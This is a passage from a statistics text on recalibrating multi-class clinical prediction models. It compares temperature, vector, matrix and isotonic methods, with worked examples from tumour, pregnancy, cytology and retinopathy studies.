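| Good at the development hospital, some classes shifted elsewhere, multinomial slopes near 1 | Changed prevalence | Class proportions at both hospitals; all panels after applying the prevalence ratios |
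| Good at the development hospital, slopes or shapes different elsewhere | Different patients, equipment or referral | Separate diagrams by age group, scanner and route of referral |
| Middle of several ordered classes wrong, or its predictions stop at a ceiling | Proportional-odds assumption | Multinomial model with the same predictors |
| Confident errors mostly between two diagnoses that experts confuse | Wrong or disputed labels | Blind second reading of the errors and of a random sample of the successes |

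## Choosing and fitting a recalibration method

Recalibration passes a trained model's probabilities through a function that brings them closer to the observed frequencies. The evaluator fits this function on a calibration set that shares no patients with the training or test sets. If data are scarce, pooled cross-validated predictions can serve as the calibration set.

The methods differ mainly in how many parameters they estimate. In the table, $K$ is the number of classes and $q$ is the number of predictor terms in a regression model.

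| Method | Parameters | With three classes | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | Overconfidence or underconfidence shared by all classes | A shift towards or away from one class |
| New intercepts only | $K-1$ | 2 | Class weights, changed prevalence | Predictions that are too extreme |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 6 | A different slope and shift for each class | Errors that depend on which other class is likely |
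| Multinomial logistic recalibration | $K(K-1)$ | 6 | The same, plus errors that depend on the other classes | Wrong effects of single predictors |
| Matrix and Dirichlet scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 12 | Much the same as logistic recalibration | The same |
| One-vs-rest Platt scaling | $2K$ | 6 | A slope and shift for each class | Curves that bend on the log-odds scale |
| One-vs-rest histogram binning | $K$ × number of bins | 15 with five bins | Curves of any shape | Errors within a bin |
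| One-vs-rest isotonic regression | Grows with the data | Varies | Any curve that never falls | Wrongly ordered patients |
| Refitting the model | $(q+1)(K-1)$ | 8 with $q=3$ | Wrong predictor effects | Missing predictors |

### Temperature scaling by hand

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

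A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 moves them further apart. The second form requires only the published probabilities, because for any one patient, the log probability differs from the logit by the same amount in every class.

In the 600-patient example, the 420 patients in the top benign bin have a mean benign prediction of 0.96. Suppose each of them has the vector (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). With $T = 1.5$, each probability is raised to the power 2/3:

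- $0.96^{2/3} = 0.973$
- $0.02^{2/3} = 0.074$, for both of the other classes.

These add up to 1.121. Dividing by that total gives (0.87, 0.07, 0.07). Pathology found 366 benign, 28 borderline and 26 malignant tumours among the 420, or proportions of (0.87, 0.07, 0.06).

The evaluator chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. The table shows this search for the same 420 patients.

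| $T$ | Recalibrated vector | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.539 |
| 1.25 | (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.485 |
| 1.5 | (0.87, 0.07, 0.07) | 0.473 |
| 2 | (0.78, 0.11, 0.11) | 0.502 |

A real fit would use each patient's own vector and estimate $T$ from patients outside the test set. But the value of 1.5 also fits the top malignant bin, where a patient with (0.0375, 0.0375, 0.925) gets a malignant probability of 0.81, equal to the observed frequency. It also agrees with the three calibration slopes of about 0.65, since dividing the logits by 1.5 multiplies them by 0.67.

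Temperature scaling raises the expected number of borderline tumours among the 420 patients from about 8 to 28, although it makes no adjustment specific to that class. Correcting the shared overconfidence therefore corrects the rare class too. This is the main reason to try temperature scaling first when a class has few cases. It uses all 600 patients to estimate $T$, whereas a separate correction for the borderline class would depend on 50.

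Two failures are worth checking for when fitting $T$. If the model classifies every patient in a small calibration set correctly, the log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and the fitted function turns every prediction into a certainty. The software can also stop before it finds the best $T$. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, found that the original public code for temperature scaling had a convergence problem and increased log loss by 0.028 on average, whereas a better implementation reduced it by 0.015. Comparing the log loss in the calibration set before and after the fit would catch an error like this. The developers have since fixed the original code.

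### What a single temperature leaves unrepaired

Temperature scaling never changes how a patient's classes rank by probability, so accuracy stays the same. For the same reason, it can't undo class weighting. In the earlier four-class example, balanced weights gave an average patient a probability of 0.25 for each class, although the prevalences ranged from 0.08 to 0.55. Temperature scaling would leave all four probabilities at 0.25 for any $T$.

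The other patient in that example had true probabilities of (0.04, 0.80, 0.10, 0.06) and predictions of (0.18, 0.52, 0.16, 0.14). With $T = 0.5$ the predictions become (0.09, 0.77, 0.08, 0.06). The prediction for the common class is nearly right, and a confidence diagram would look nearly right too, but the predicted probability of the rarest class is still more than twice its true value. Dividing out the weights is the better repair when the evaluator knows them.

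Temperature scaling can change how patients rank by their probability of a given class, even though it preserves the order of the classes within each patient. Suppose patient A has the vector (0.48, 0.51, 0.01) and patient B has (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). B has the higher probability of class 1 before scaling, but with $T = 2$, A's becomes 0.46 and B's becomes 0.41. The AUC for a single class can therefore change slightly after temperature scaling, which is impossible with a yes/no outcome.

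### A slope and an intercept for each class

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier $w_i$ and intercept $b_i$:

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{w_i z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j z_j + b_j}}.$$

Setting every $w_i$ to $1/T$ and every $b_i$ to 0 reduces this to temperature scaling, as *probly* (2026) notes. Setting every $w_i$ to 1 leaves only the intercepts, and choosing $b_i = -\ln(\text{weight}_i)$ then has the same effect as dividing out the class weights. Adding the same number to every intercept doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so one intercept is redundant and three classes need five free parameters rather than six.

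The intermediate option is to fit one shared temperature plus intercepts, which takes $K$ free parameters. It suits a model that is both overfitted and trained with weights, where the slopes are similar but the O/E ratios are still wrong after temperature scaling.

When the classes have different multipliers, the hospital must supply the same kind of input that the evaluator used for the fit, whether raw logits or logarithms of the probabilities. Adding 10 to all of a patient's logits leaves the original probabilities unchanged. But if the multipliers are 1 and 0.5, the same addition raises one scaled logit by 10 and the other by 5, which changes the recalibrated probabilities.

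How much vector scaling improves on temperature scaling depends on whether the classes are miscalibrated in different ways. Guo and colleagues found that the fitted multipliers were nearly equal across classes in their image and text networks, so the two methods gave almost the same result. In a small three-class example from Silva Filho and colleagues, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of the third class, and vector scaling also worsened it, but somewhat less.

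### Matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Matrix scaling lets every logit influence every class's probability. It replaces the vector of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix, and then applies the softmax. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, applies the same formula to the log probabilities and penalises large off-diagonal entries in $W$ and large intercepts in $b$.

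The extra entries can correct an error that depends on the alternative diagnosis. In the earlier six-row example, a matrix could lower the predicted probability of class 3 when class 2 is likely and raise it when class 1 is likely, which a single temperature can't do.

The larger family also has theoretical support. Berta and colleagues show that matrix scaling is exactly the right correction if the logits within each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in all classes. If the spreads differ, the correction also needs squared terms, for a total of 39 parameters with three classes.

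Matrix scaling can overfit. Guo and colleagues fitted it to a network that sorts photographs into 200 bird species, using 2,897 images to estimate about 40,000 parameters. The ECE rose from 9.2% to 21.1%, whereas temperature scaling reduced it to 1.9%. For a ten-class network with 5,000 images, matrix scaling did almost as well as temperature scaling (an ECE of 1.0%, against 0.8%).

Most clinical classifiers have few classes, but their calibration sets are also small. The benchmark by Berta and colleagues is closer to that situation. It includes 1,365 experiments, covering seven types of model on three splits of each of 65 multi-class tabular data sets. The table shows the average change on test data, where negative values are improvements.

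| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling with penalty | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling with penalty | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Matrix scaling without a penalty increased log loss on almost half the data sets. The penalised version starts from temperature scaling and penalises every departure from it, more heavily when there are few patients or many parameters. It was the only method that beat all the others by a statistically significant margin. Dirichlet calibration was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Berta and colleagues used one default penalty instead of tuning it on each data set, as Kull and colleagues recommend. They skipped the tuning because the method was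 already slow to fit.

Das and colleagues also shrink their correction towards no change, on the grounds that medical calibration sets often have only 100 to 1,000 cases. Their method works on the log-ratios between classes and has six parameters for three classes. As they state it, though, the diagonal entries of the matrix must average 1, so the method could not multiply all the log-ratios by 0.67, which is the correction the 600-patient model needs. With two classes, this constraint would fix the slope at 1, which contradicts their proof that the method then becomes Platt scaling. The method is better used without the constraint.

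Barufaldi, da Nobrega and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Segmentation of Breast Tissue and Suspicious Findings*, applied Dirichlet calibration to simulated breast X-rays. Their network labels each pixel as background or skin, fatty tissue, dense tissue or lesion. Before recalibration, only about 40% of pixels with a predicted lesion probability of about 0.95 belonged to a lesion. Recalibrating on 24 images brought the lesion calibration curve much closer to the diagonal in 48 test images. At two false alarms per image, the share of lesions found rose from 76.0% to 81.3%.

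Barufaldi and colleagues trained their network with a weighted loss, and lesions were by far the rarest class, so much of the original error, which they describe as overconfidence, was probably the overestimation that weights produce. If the weights were the whole cause, a relative weight of about 28 would turn a true probability of 40% into a predicted 95%, and new intercepts might have been enough to correct it.

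### Repairing one class at a time

A one-vs-rest method fits a separate yes/no recalibration for each class. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the class's score or log-odds $s_i$:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i s_i + b_i)}}.$$

Histogram binning replaces every prediction in a bin with the bin's observed frequency. Isotonic regression does the same with bins that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm chooses. The $K$ results for a patient rarely sum to one, so the last step divides each by their total:

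$$p_i' = \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}.$$

This renormalisation can disturb the calibration the evaluator just fitted. Suppose the evaluator uses the 600-patient tables as a histogram-binning map, and a new patient has predictions of (0.10, 0.45, 0.45).

| Class | Prediction | Observed frequency in its bin | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borderline | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
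| Malignant | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Renormalising lowers the malignant probability from 0.58 to 0.48 for reasons unrelated to malignant tumours. For a patient with predicted probabilities of (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), the three frequencies add up to 0.996, so renormalising changes almost nothing. It therefore mostly affects patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. Any check of a one-vs-rest method has to use the renormalised probabilities.

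Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, report that one-vs-rest isotonic regression has performed worse than parametric methods in multi-class problems. They propose two versions that account for the requirement that class probabilities sum to one during fitting, and these consistently improved log loss and ECE on text and image data.

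Binning also discards differences within a bin. With five equal bins, all 575 patients with a borderline prediction of 0.2 or less get a new probability of about 0.06. A clinic that refers patients at 5% would then refer all 600, although frequencies in the narrower bins ranged from 3% to 23% within that group.

### How flexible methods overfit a class with few cases

The borderline bin from 0.6 to 0.8 held four patients, three of whom had borderline tumours, so histogram binning would give every future patient in that range a probability of 0.75. If the true frequency is 0.7, then in 24% of calibration sets with four patients in this bin the fitted value would be 1, and in 35% it would be 0.5 or less. The recalibrated probability can easily be worse than the original prediction of 0.70.

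Isotonic regression performs worst at the two ends of the scale. At the top, the fitted curve reaches 1 whenever the patient with the highest prediction has the disease. If that patient's true risk is 70%, this happens in 70% of calibration sets, and the curve then assigns some future patients a 100% risk.

At the bottom of the ranking, isotonic regression gives every patient below the first case a probability of exactly 0. The borderline class had 12 cases among the 400 patients with predictions under 0.01. If their order within that group is random, about 30 patients rank below the first case. The true risk in the group is 3%, so among 30 new patients like them there is a 60% chance of at least one borderline tumour. A single such case makes the log loss infinite, and renormalising doesn't help because 0 stays 0. Consistent with this, Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression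 was about as good as temperature scaling on the Brier score but the worst method on log loss.

A common class is affected much less because its bins hold more cases and its curve has fewer steps caused by chance. The same method can therefore improve calibration for the benign class and worsen it for the borderline class.

The problem is worse when class proportions differ between hospitals. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) examines recalibration across many sites that cannot share their data. In an experiment with photographs split across 100 simulated sites, each with a different mix of classes, histogram binning raised accuracy on each site's own data but lowered it considerably on the data as a whole.

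### Multinomial logistic recalibration

Medical statisticians usually recalibrate a regression model with the straight-line version of the regression behind Van Hoorde and colleagues' calibration plot. For three classes, with $L_i = \ln(p_i/p_1)$, the equations are

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=2)}{P(Y=1)} = a_2 + s_{22}L_2 + s_{23}L_3,$$

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=3)}{P(Y=1)} = a_3 + s_{32}L_2 + s_{33}L_3.$$

If the original model is correct for the new patients, $s_{22}$ and $s_{33}$ are 1 and the other four numbers are 0. Matrix scaling can make the same corrections as this method when its inputs are log-probabilities centred to average zero for each patient, so the same method has different names in the two literatures.

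The methotrexate model for rheumatoid arthritis is an example. Its calibration slope fell from 1.01 in development to 0.78 in new patients. The reference outcome is failure to reach low disease activity within six months, and the five predictors are age, sex, a disease activity score, a disability score and the antibody rheumatoid factor.

Gehringer and colleagues show how to write the correction back into the model. Each $L$ is itself a sum of coefficients times predictors, so the new coefficient for age in the first equation is

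$$\beta'_{2,\text{age}} = s_{22}\,\beta_{2,\text{age}} + s_{23}\,\beta_{3,\text{age}},$$

and the new intercept is $a_2 + s_{22}\beta_{2,0} + s_{23}\beta_{3,0}$. With invented values of 0.50 and 0.20 for the two age coefficients, 0.78 for $s_{22}$ and 0.10 for $s_{23}$, the new coefficient is $0.39 + 0.02 = 0.41$. The hospital can then install one updated formula and needs no second step after the model.

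The methotrexate model also underestimated how many patients would reach low disease activity, with an intercept of 0.53. Gehringer and colleagues suggest that a difference in outcome proportions could explain this. In the development data, 45% of patients did not reach low disease activity, 46% did, and 9% stopped because of side effects. In the new data, the proportions were 40%, 45% and 15%. By the prevalence rule, though, that change would shift the intercept for the first two outcomes by only $\ln\frac{45/40}{46/45} = 0.10$.

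A difference between the patients seems a better explanation. The new patients had more severe disease, with a median activity score of 4.6 compared with 4.2 and a median disability score of 1.6 compared with 1.0. The model presumably therefore gave them a lower chance of low disease activity, but nearly the same share reached it. New intercepts and slopes would correct this on average. If the effect of disease severity differs between the two populations, only refitting would correct it for individual patients.

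### Updating the pregnancy model

Van Calster and colleagues (2017) compared several levels of repair on M4, the model for pregnancies that do not show on ultrasound. M4 has three predictor terms based on two measurements of a pregnancy hormone. Its developers used data from 197 women, only 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy, so overfitting was likely. The table gives Brier scores, corrected for optimism by bootstrapping, for the two groups of new patients.

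| Update | Parameters | Same hospital, later patients | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.172 | 0.286 |
| New intercepts | 2 | 0.165 | 0.278 |
| New intercepts and slopes | 6 | 0.158 | 0.267 |
| Refitting | 8 | 0.157 | 0.266 |
| Refitting with progesterone added | 10 | 0.150 | 0.262 |

Updating the intercepts alone gave about half the improvement of updating both intercepts and slopes at the first hospital, and somewhat less than half at the second. Updating the slopes mattered most for ectopic pregnancy compared with a pregnancy in the womb, where logistic recalibration raised them from 0.71 and 0.44 to 0.97 and 0.98. The AUC for that pair also rose at the first hospital, from 0.89 to 0.91, because the two log-ratios changed by different amounts.

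To choose between the levels, Van Calster and colleagues propose a closed testing procedure. It compares refitting with each simpler option in turn and stops at the first one that fits about as well:

1. Compare refitting with the original model. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise compare refitting with new intercepts. If the difference is not significant, use new intercepts.
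3. Otherwise compare refitting with new intercepts and slopes. If the difference is not significant, use those, and if it is, refit.

Each step is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the two models make the observed outcomes. Because the tests run in a fixed order, each can use the same significance level without raising the overall rate of false alarms. For M4, the tests had 8, 6 and 2 degrees of freedom, and all had p-values below 0.0001 at both hospitals, so the procedure selected refitting.

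Yet refitting improved the Brier score by only 0.001 over logistic recalibration. With 1,422 patients at the first hospital, a test can detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the gain deserves as much weight as the p-value. Both hospitals had enough data for refitting, with more than 120 ectopic pregnancies each for six predictor coefficients. At a hospital with only 30 ectopic pregnancies, logistic recalibration would have been safer despite its slightly worse fit. When a model has fewer predictor terms than classes, refitting needs no more parameters than logistic recalibration, so this trade-off doesn't arise.

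### A test that names the faulty classes

The recalibration method in Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, doubles as a test. It drops the cross terms from the logistic equations. If $x_j$ is the original probability of class $j$, $g_j$ the recalibrated one and $c$ the reference class, then

$$\ln\frac{g_j}{g_c} = \ln\delta_j + \gamma_j \ln\frac{x_j}{x_c}.$$

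There are $2(K-1)$ parameters, and a calibrated model has every $\delta_j$ and $\gamma_j$ equal to 1. The test compares the likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ of the outcomes under those values with the likelihood under the fitted ones:

$$\lambda = -2\ln\frac{\mathcal{L}(\delta = \gamma = 1)}{\mathcal{L}(\hat\delta, \hat\gamma)}.$$

If the model is calibrated and the sample is large, $\lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2(K-1)$ degrees of freedom. Without the cross terms, the result depends on the choice of reference class, although Vennos and colleagues found this effect to be very small in practice.

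The method was first applied to a network that sorts images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, into ten classes. Each recalibration was fitted on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000.

| Method | ECE for confidence | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | below 0.001 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| Vennos and colleagues' method | 0.021 | 0.133 |
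| Histogram binning | 0.025 | 0.337 |

Temperature scaling tied for the best ECE, but the test still rejected the hypothesis that its probabilities were calibrated. The rejection was due to the cat and dog classes. ECE could not show this because it was pooled over all the classes.

The fitted parameters explain both results. In the larger set, all nine values of $\gamma$ were between 0.62 and 0.73, so the network was overconfident to a similar degree across classes, and one temperature could correct most of the error. But with trucks as the reference class, $\delta$ was 2.0 for cats and 3.1 for dogs. The network gave these two classes too little probability even after its overconfidence was corrected, and only an intercept can fix that.

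A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that the other three methods achieved calibration. The test checks only for errors of one shape, which Vennos and colleagues' own method and vector scaling are designed to remove.

Their second case is a random forest that sorts people into seven categories of body weight. They fitted 12 parameters on 396 people and tested the result on 132. The ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.073, and the p-value rose from 0.014 to 0.167. All the fitted slopes were well above 1, which matches the underconfidence that averaging over trees produces.

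This is much weaker evidence than the first case. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.1%, which is only three more people classified correctly. Chance alone can produce an ECE of 0.073 in such a small test set. A perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence in every prediction would have an average ECE of about 0.1 if there were 12 bins of 11 people each. One of the fitted slopes was 4.7, with a standard error of almost 1, so another sample of 396 might have given a rather different repair.

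Vennos and colleagues left temperature and vector scaling out of this comparison because a forest has no logits. Both methods can use the logarithms of the forest's probabilities instead, as Berta and colleagues do. The only obstacle is that the logarithm is minus infinity when no tree votes for a class, so the evaluator has to replace zeros with a small positive number. The method of Vennos and colleagues requires the same step. Since the slopes were above 1 in every class, a single temperature below 1 would have been an obvious method to include.

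### Changing the training instead

Developers can also try to prevent miscalibration during training, for example by penalising large weights more strongly or using a loss function that rewards extreme confidence less. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) adds an "unknown" class and penalises the network when it scores a wrong class above "unknown". On four benchmark data sets, this gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration than earlier training methods.

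Such methods need no calibration set, which helps when data are scarce. But they require retraining, which a hospital that has bought a model usually can't do, and they can't adjust in advance for the class proportions at a new site. Whether a model's calibration is good enough also depends on the standard used. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues call a model acceptably calibrated for less critical tasks if its ECE is below 10%. The uncorrected 600-patient model would meet that standard, with an ECE for confidence of about 0.09.

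### A decision rule

The cause of the miscalibration determines which kind of repair can work.

| Finding | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| Similar slopes in all classes, free intercepts near 0 | Temperature scaling |
| Known class weights or a known change in prevalence | Divide out the weights or apply the prevalence ratios |
| Slopes near 1 but O/E ratios wrong, cause unknown | New intercepts |
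| Similar slopes, O/E ratios still wrong after temperature scaling | One temperature plus intercepts |
| Clearly different slopes between classes | Vector scaling |
| Errors in one class that depend on the likely alternative | Logistic recalibration or penalised matrix scaling |
| A bent curve in a class with many cases | Isotonic regression for all classes, checked after renormalising |
| Wrong predictor effects or a wrong model form | Refitting |
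| Disputed diagnoses | Better labels before any recalibration |

The number of cases in the rarest class then limits how far down that list the evaluator can go. An intercept estimated from $n$ cases has a standard error of at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the log scale. With 10 cases, the correction could be wrong by a factor of almost 2 in either direction, as large as the borderline error it is meant to fix. The factor is about 1.5 with 25 cases and about 1.2 with 100.

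| Cases of the rarest class in the calibration set | Most complex repair to consider |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | Temperature scaling, or a correction with known weights or prevalences |
| 25 to 100 | One temperature plus intercepts |
| 100 to 200 | Vector scaling or logistic recalibration, preferably with a penalty |
| More than 200 | Penalised matrix scaling or isotonic regression; refitting if there are enough cases per coefficient |

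Parts of this rule are well supported. Guo and colleagues and Berta and colleagues both show that matrix scaling overfits without a penalty, and the arithmetic for isotonic regression holds for any rare class. For refitting, Van Calster and colleagues (2017) suggest at least 10 cases of the smallest class per coefficient, and preferably 20. However, they take these figures from work on yes/no outcomes and say that models with several classes need their own research. The boundaries at 25, 100 and 200 are judgement calls. They matter less with a penalised method, which stays close to temperature scaling when there are few data.

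If two methods seem reasonable, the evaluator can compare their log loss by cross-validation within the calibration set, leaving the test set untouched. To choose between temperature scaling and vector scaling, the evaluator can also use a likelihood-ratio test, since temperature scaling is a special case of vector scaling. With three classes, that test has four degrees of freedom.

For the ovarian tumour model, a calibration set with the same mix as the 600 patients would contain about 50 borderline tumours. The model's slopes are similar and its free intercepts are near zero, so the method to use under the rule is temperature scaling with $T$ near 1.5. Adding intercepts would be the next step only if the borderline O/E ratio remained clearly above 1 after temperature scaling.

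## Checking the repaired model on new patients and at clinical thresholds

To find out whether a recalibration works, the evaluator has to test it on patients who weren't used to fit either the model or the recalibration, and then on patients from another hospital, because a recalibration nearly always looks good on the patients used to fit it.

### Splitting the patients and repeating the checks

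The full procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the patients, rather than their images or visits, into a training set, a calibration set and a test set.
2. Train the model on the first set, fit the recalibration on the second, and freeze both.
3. Apply the frozen model and repair to the test set and redraw every class-specific diagram.
4. Recalculate the O/E ratio, slope and log loss for each class, and confirm that no class got worse.
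5. Compare the decisions before and after the repair at the thresholds the clinic uses.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at another hospital without refitting anything.

If cross-validated (out-of-fold) predictions replace the calibration set, the test set is still necessary, because the final model differs slightly from the models whose predictions were used for recalibration.

Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, show how much splitting and resampling by patient can matter. Their external test set had 1,744 retinal photographs from 874 people, and the disease grades of a person's two eyes correlated at 0.84. They estimated that the photographs carried about as much information as 948 independent ones.

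Suppose a separate calibration set gives a temperature of 1.5 for the ovarian tumour model. The table shows roughly how this affects the totals in the 600 test patients.

| Class | Observed cases | Expected before | Expected after | O/E before | O/E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 400 | 431.8 | 400 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Borderline | 50 | 24.8 | 53 | 2.02 | 0.95 |
| Malignant | 150 | 143.4 | 147 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

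All three totals improve. The borderline ratio of 0.95 does not justify another repair, because with 50 cases chance alone could shift it by about 0.26 in either direction. To decide whether a class got worse, the evaluator should compare the two versions on the same patients. Each bootstrap sample then gives one difference in log loss per class, and the interval for that difference is much narrower than two separate intervals would suggest.

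### A clean split in cervical cytology

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, used separate data for training, calibration and testing. They sorted 962 images of cervical cells into four categories: negative (612 images), low-grade lesion (113), high-grade lesion (163) and carcinoma (74). In each round of five-fold cross-validation, they trained on 85% of the training part, fitted a temperature on the other 15%, and calculated all results on the held-out fold. The calibration part therefore had about 115 images, of which about nine showed carcinoma, which is enough to fit a single temperature but little else.

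| Network | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 0.250 | 0.0726 | 0.0037 |
| TinyViT-5M | 0.250 | 0.0852 | 0.0084 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.401 | 0.0830 | 0.0127 |

All three networks were underconfident, so the repair made their predictions more extreme. The temperature for the first two was 0.25, the lowest in the search range, so a lower one might have fitted better.

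Albzour and Lam link the underconfidence to weighted sampling, but label smoothing is a likelier cause. Weights have almost no effect when a model separates the classes almost perfectly, and Swin-Tiny classified 959 of the 962 images correctly. Label smoothing trains a network towards a confidence slightly below 1. They used a smoothing value of 0.1 in a companion study, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026). With four classes, that value pulls the confidence towards 0.925. The gap between 0.925 and Swin-Tiny's accuracy of 99.7% is 0.072, almost exactly its ECE before recalibration.

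The low ECE afterwards is weak evidence of good calibration, because a model that assigned 100% probability to its prediction for every image and made the same three errors would have an ECE of 3/962, or 0.003. All the errors were confusions between high-grade lesions and carcinoma, so those two classes needed their own diagrams, but the study included only confidence diagrams. The data were also split by image, with no described grouping by patient, which could account for some of the near-perfect accuracy.

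### A repair that failed in another hospital

Zhang, Ning and colleagues tested their repair more severely in *Interpretable machine learning for multiclass trajectory prediction in cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome stage* (2026). The syndrome combines heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and doctors grade it from stage 0 to stage 4. The researchers followed 2,971 adults from a Chinese national survey who were aged 45 or over and at stages 0 to 3 in 2011, and predicted how each person's stage would change by 2015.

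| Class | Change in stage | Survey participants | Outside hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Down | 235 (7.9%) | 19 (6.5%) |
| Stable | None | 1,649 (55.5%) | 111 (38.1%) |
| Mild progression | Up by one | 654 (22.0%) | 106 (36.4%) |
| Rapid progression | Up by two or more | 433 (14.6%) | 55 (18.9%) |

They trained six models on 2,379 participants and tested them on the other 592. The models were penalised logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost, a second boosted-tree model, a support vector machine and a stacked model that combined the three tree-based ones. All six used class weights inversely proportional to class size.

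The raw probabilities were too low for the stable class and too high for improvement, which is the usual effect of such weights. Across models and classes, the O/E ratios ran from 0.304 to 2.145. With these weights, a model that couldn't separate the classes at all would have O/E ratios of 0.32 for improvement and 2.2 for the stable class. The worst model, the stacked one, was apparently close to that. The slopes ran from 0.814 to 3.823. Weights alone don't explain a slope near 4, so the stacked model probably also had too strong a penalty on its coefficients.

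Zhang and colleagues then fitted Platt scaling on out-of-fold predictions from the training set and applied it unchanged to the test set.

| Measure, range over models and classes | Raw, test set | After Platt scaling, test set | After frozen recalibration, outside hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 0.814 to 3.823 | 0.815 to 1.356 | 0.317 to 1.504 |
| O/E ratio | 0.304 to 2.145 | 0.872 to 1.069 | – |
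| Brier score, summed over classes | 0.524 to 0.678 | 0.503 to 0.523 | No improvement on raw |

The repair worked well in the test set. Predicting the overall class proportions for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.616, so the raw logistic regression (0.656) and stacked model (0.678) were worse than this baseline. After Platt scaling, all six models beat it by 15% to 18%. The average AUC changed by at most 0.007. These results show that the worst errors shrank, but not whether every class improved in every model.

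The frozen repair failed on the outside patients, 291 people treated at a hospital in Xining. The slopes again varied widely, and the Brier score did not improve. Differences in class proportions explain part of this, since mild progression was 1.65 times as common as in the survey. But a change in proportions mostly shifts the intercepts, so the spread in slopes suggests that the predictors also related differently to the outcome. The hospital patients had a median follow-up of about two years instead of four, so the outcome had a different meaning. Sampling error contributed too, especially for the improvement class, which had only 19 cases.

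Some of the deterioration could come from the change of model. The test-set figures are for models with 60 predictors, while the outside figures are for smaller versions with six predictors, one of which the hospital had not recorded.

Ranking held up better than calibration. The six-predictor XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.798 for rapid progression in Xining. A cut-off chosen on the survey data flagged 35% of the hospital patients, including 39 of the 55 who progressed rapidly. A clinic could therefore still use the model to decide whom to see first, but not to tell those patients their risk.

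### Retinopathy: good calibration in India, overconfidence in France

Poyrazer and colleagues found a similar failure with temperature scaling. They took three pretrained image networks, left them unchanged, and trained a small classifier on top of each to detect diabetic damage to the retina. They used 3,662 photographs from India for development and the 1,744 photographs from France as the outside test. One task was to decide whether the patient needed referral, and the other was to assign one of five severity grades.

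The table gives the yes/no results after temperature scaling.

| Network | ECE, India | ECE, France | Brier score, France (no-skill 0.193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| RETFound | 0.018 | 0.086 | 0.185 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.022 | 0.149 | 0.182 |

Temperature scaling had little to correct in the Indian data, where the ECE was already between 0.015 and 0.024. In the French data, all three networks' confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points in most bins. Applying the temperatures fitted on the Indian data changed the French ECE by no more than 0.014, and slightly worsened it for RETFound.

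RETFound has the lowest ECE in France, but its Brier score is barely better than the no-skill score. Poyrazer and colleagues attribute the low ECE to predictions clustering near 0.5, where low confidence roughly matches low accuracy. The model's AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.697, and recalibration cannot restore that lost discrimination.

For the five-class task, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.029 to 0.039 in India, but in France it was 0.216 for MedSigLIP and 0.208 for RETFound. A baseline that predicted the overall proportions of the five grades for every French photograph would have a summed Brier score of 0.594. MedSigLIP scored better, at 0.536, but RETFound (0.673) and EfficientNet-B0 (0.678) scored worse. Testing only the yes/no task would have missed how unreliable the grades were.

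### Net benefit

Calibration measures treat an error of 0.05 the same way wherever it occurs. A clinic cares more about errors that change a decision, and net benefit measures those. For a treatment threshold $t$ and $N$ patients,

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The last factor is the ratio of harm to benefit that the threshold implies. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, therefore compare a model with treating nobody or treating everybody, whichever has the higher net benefit.

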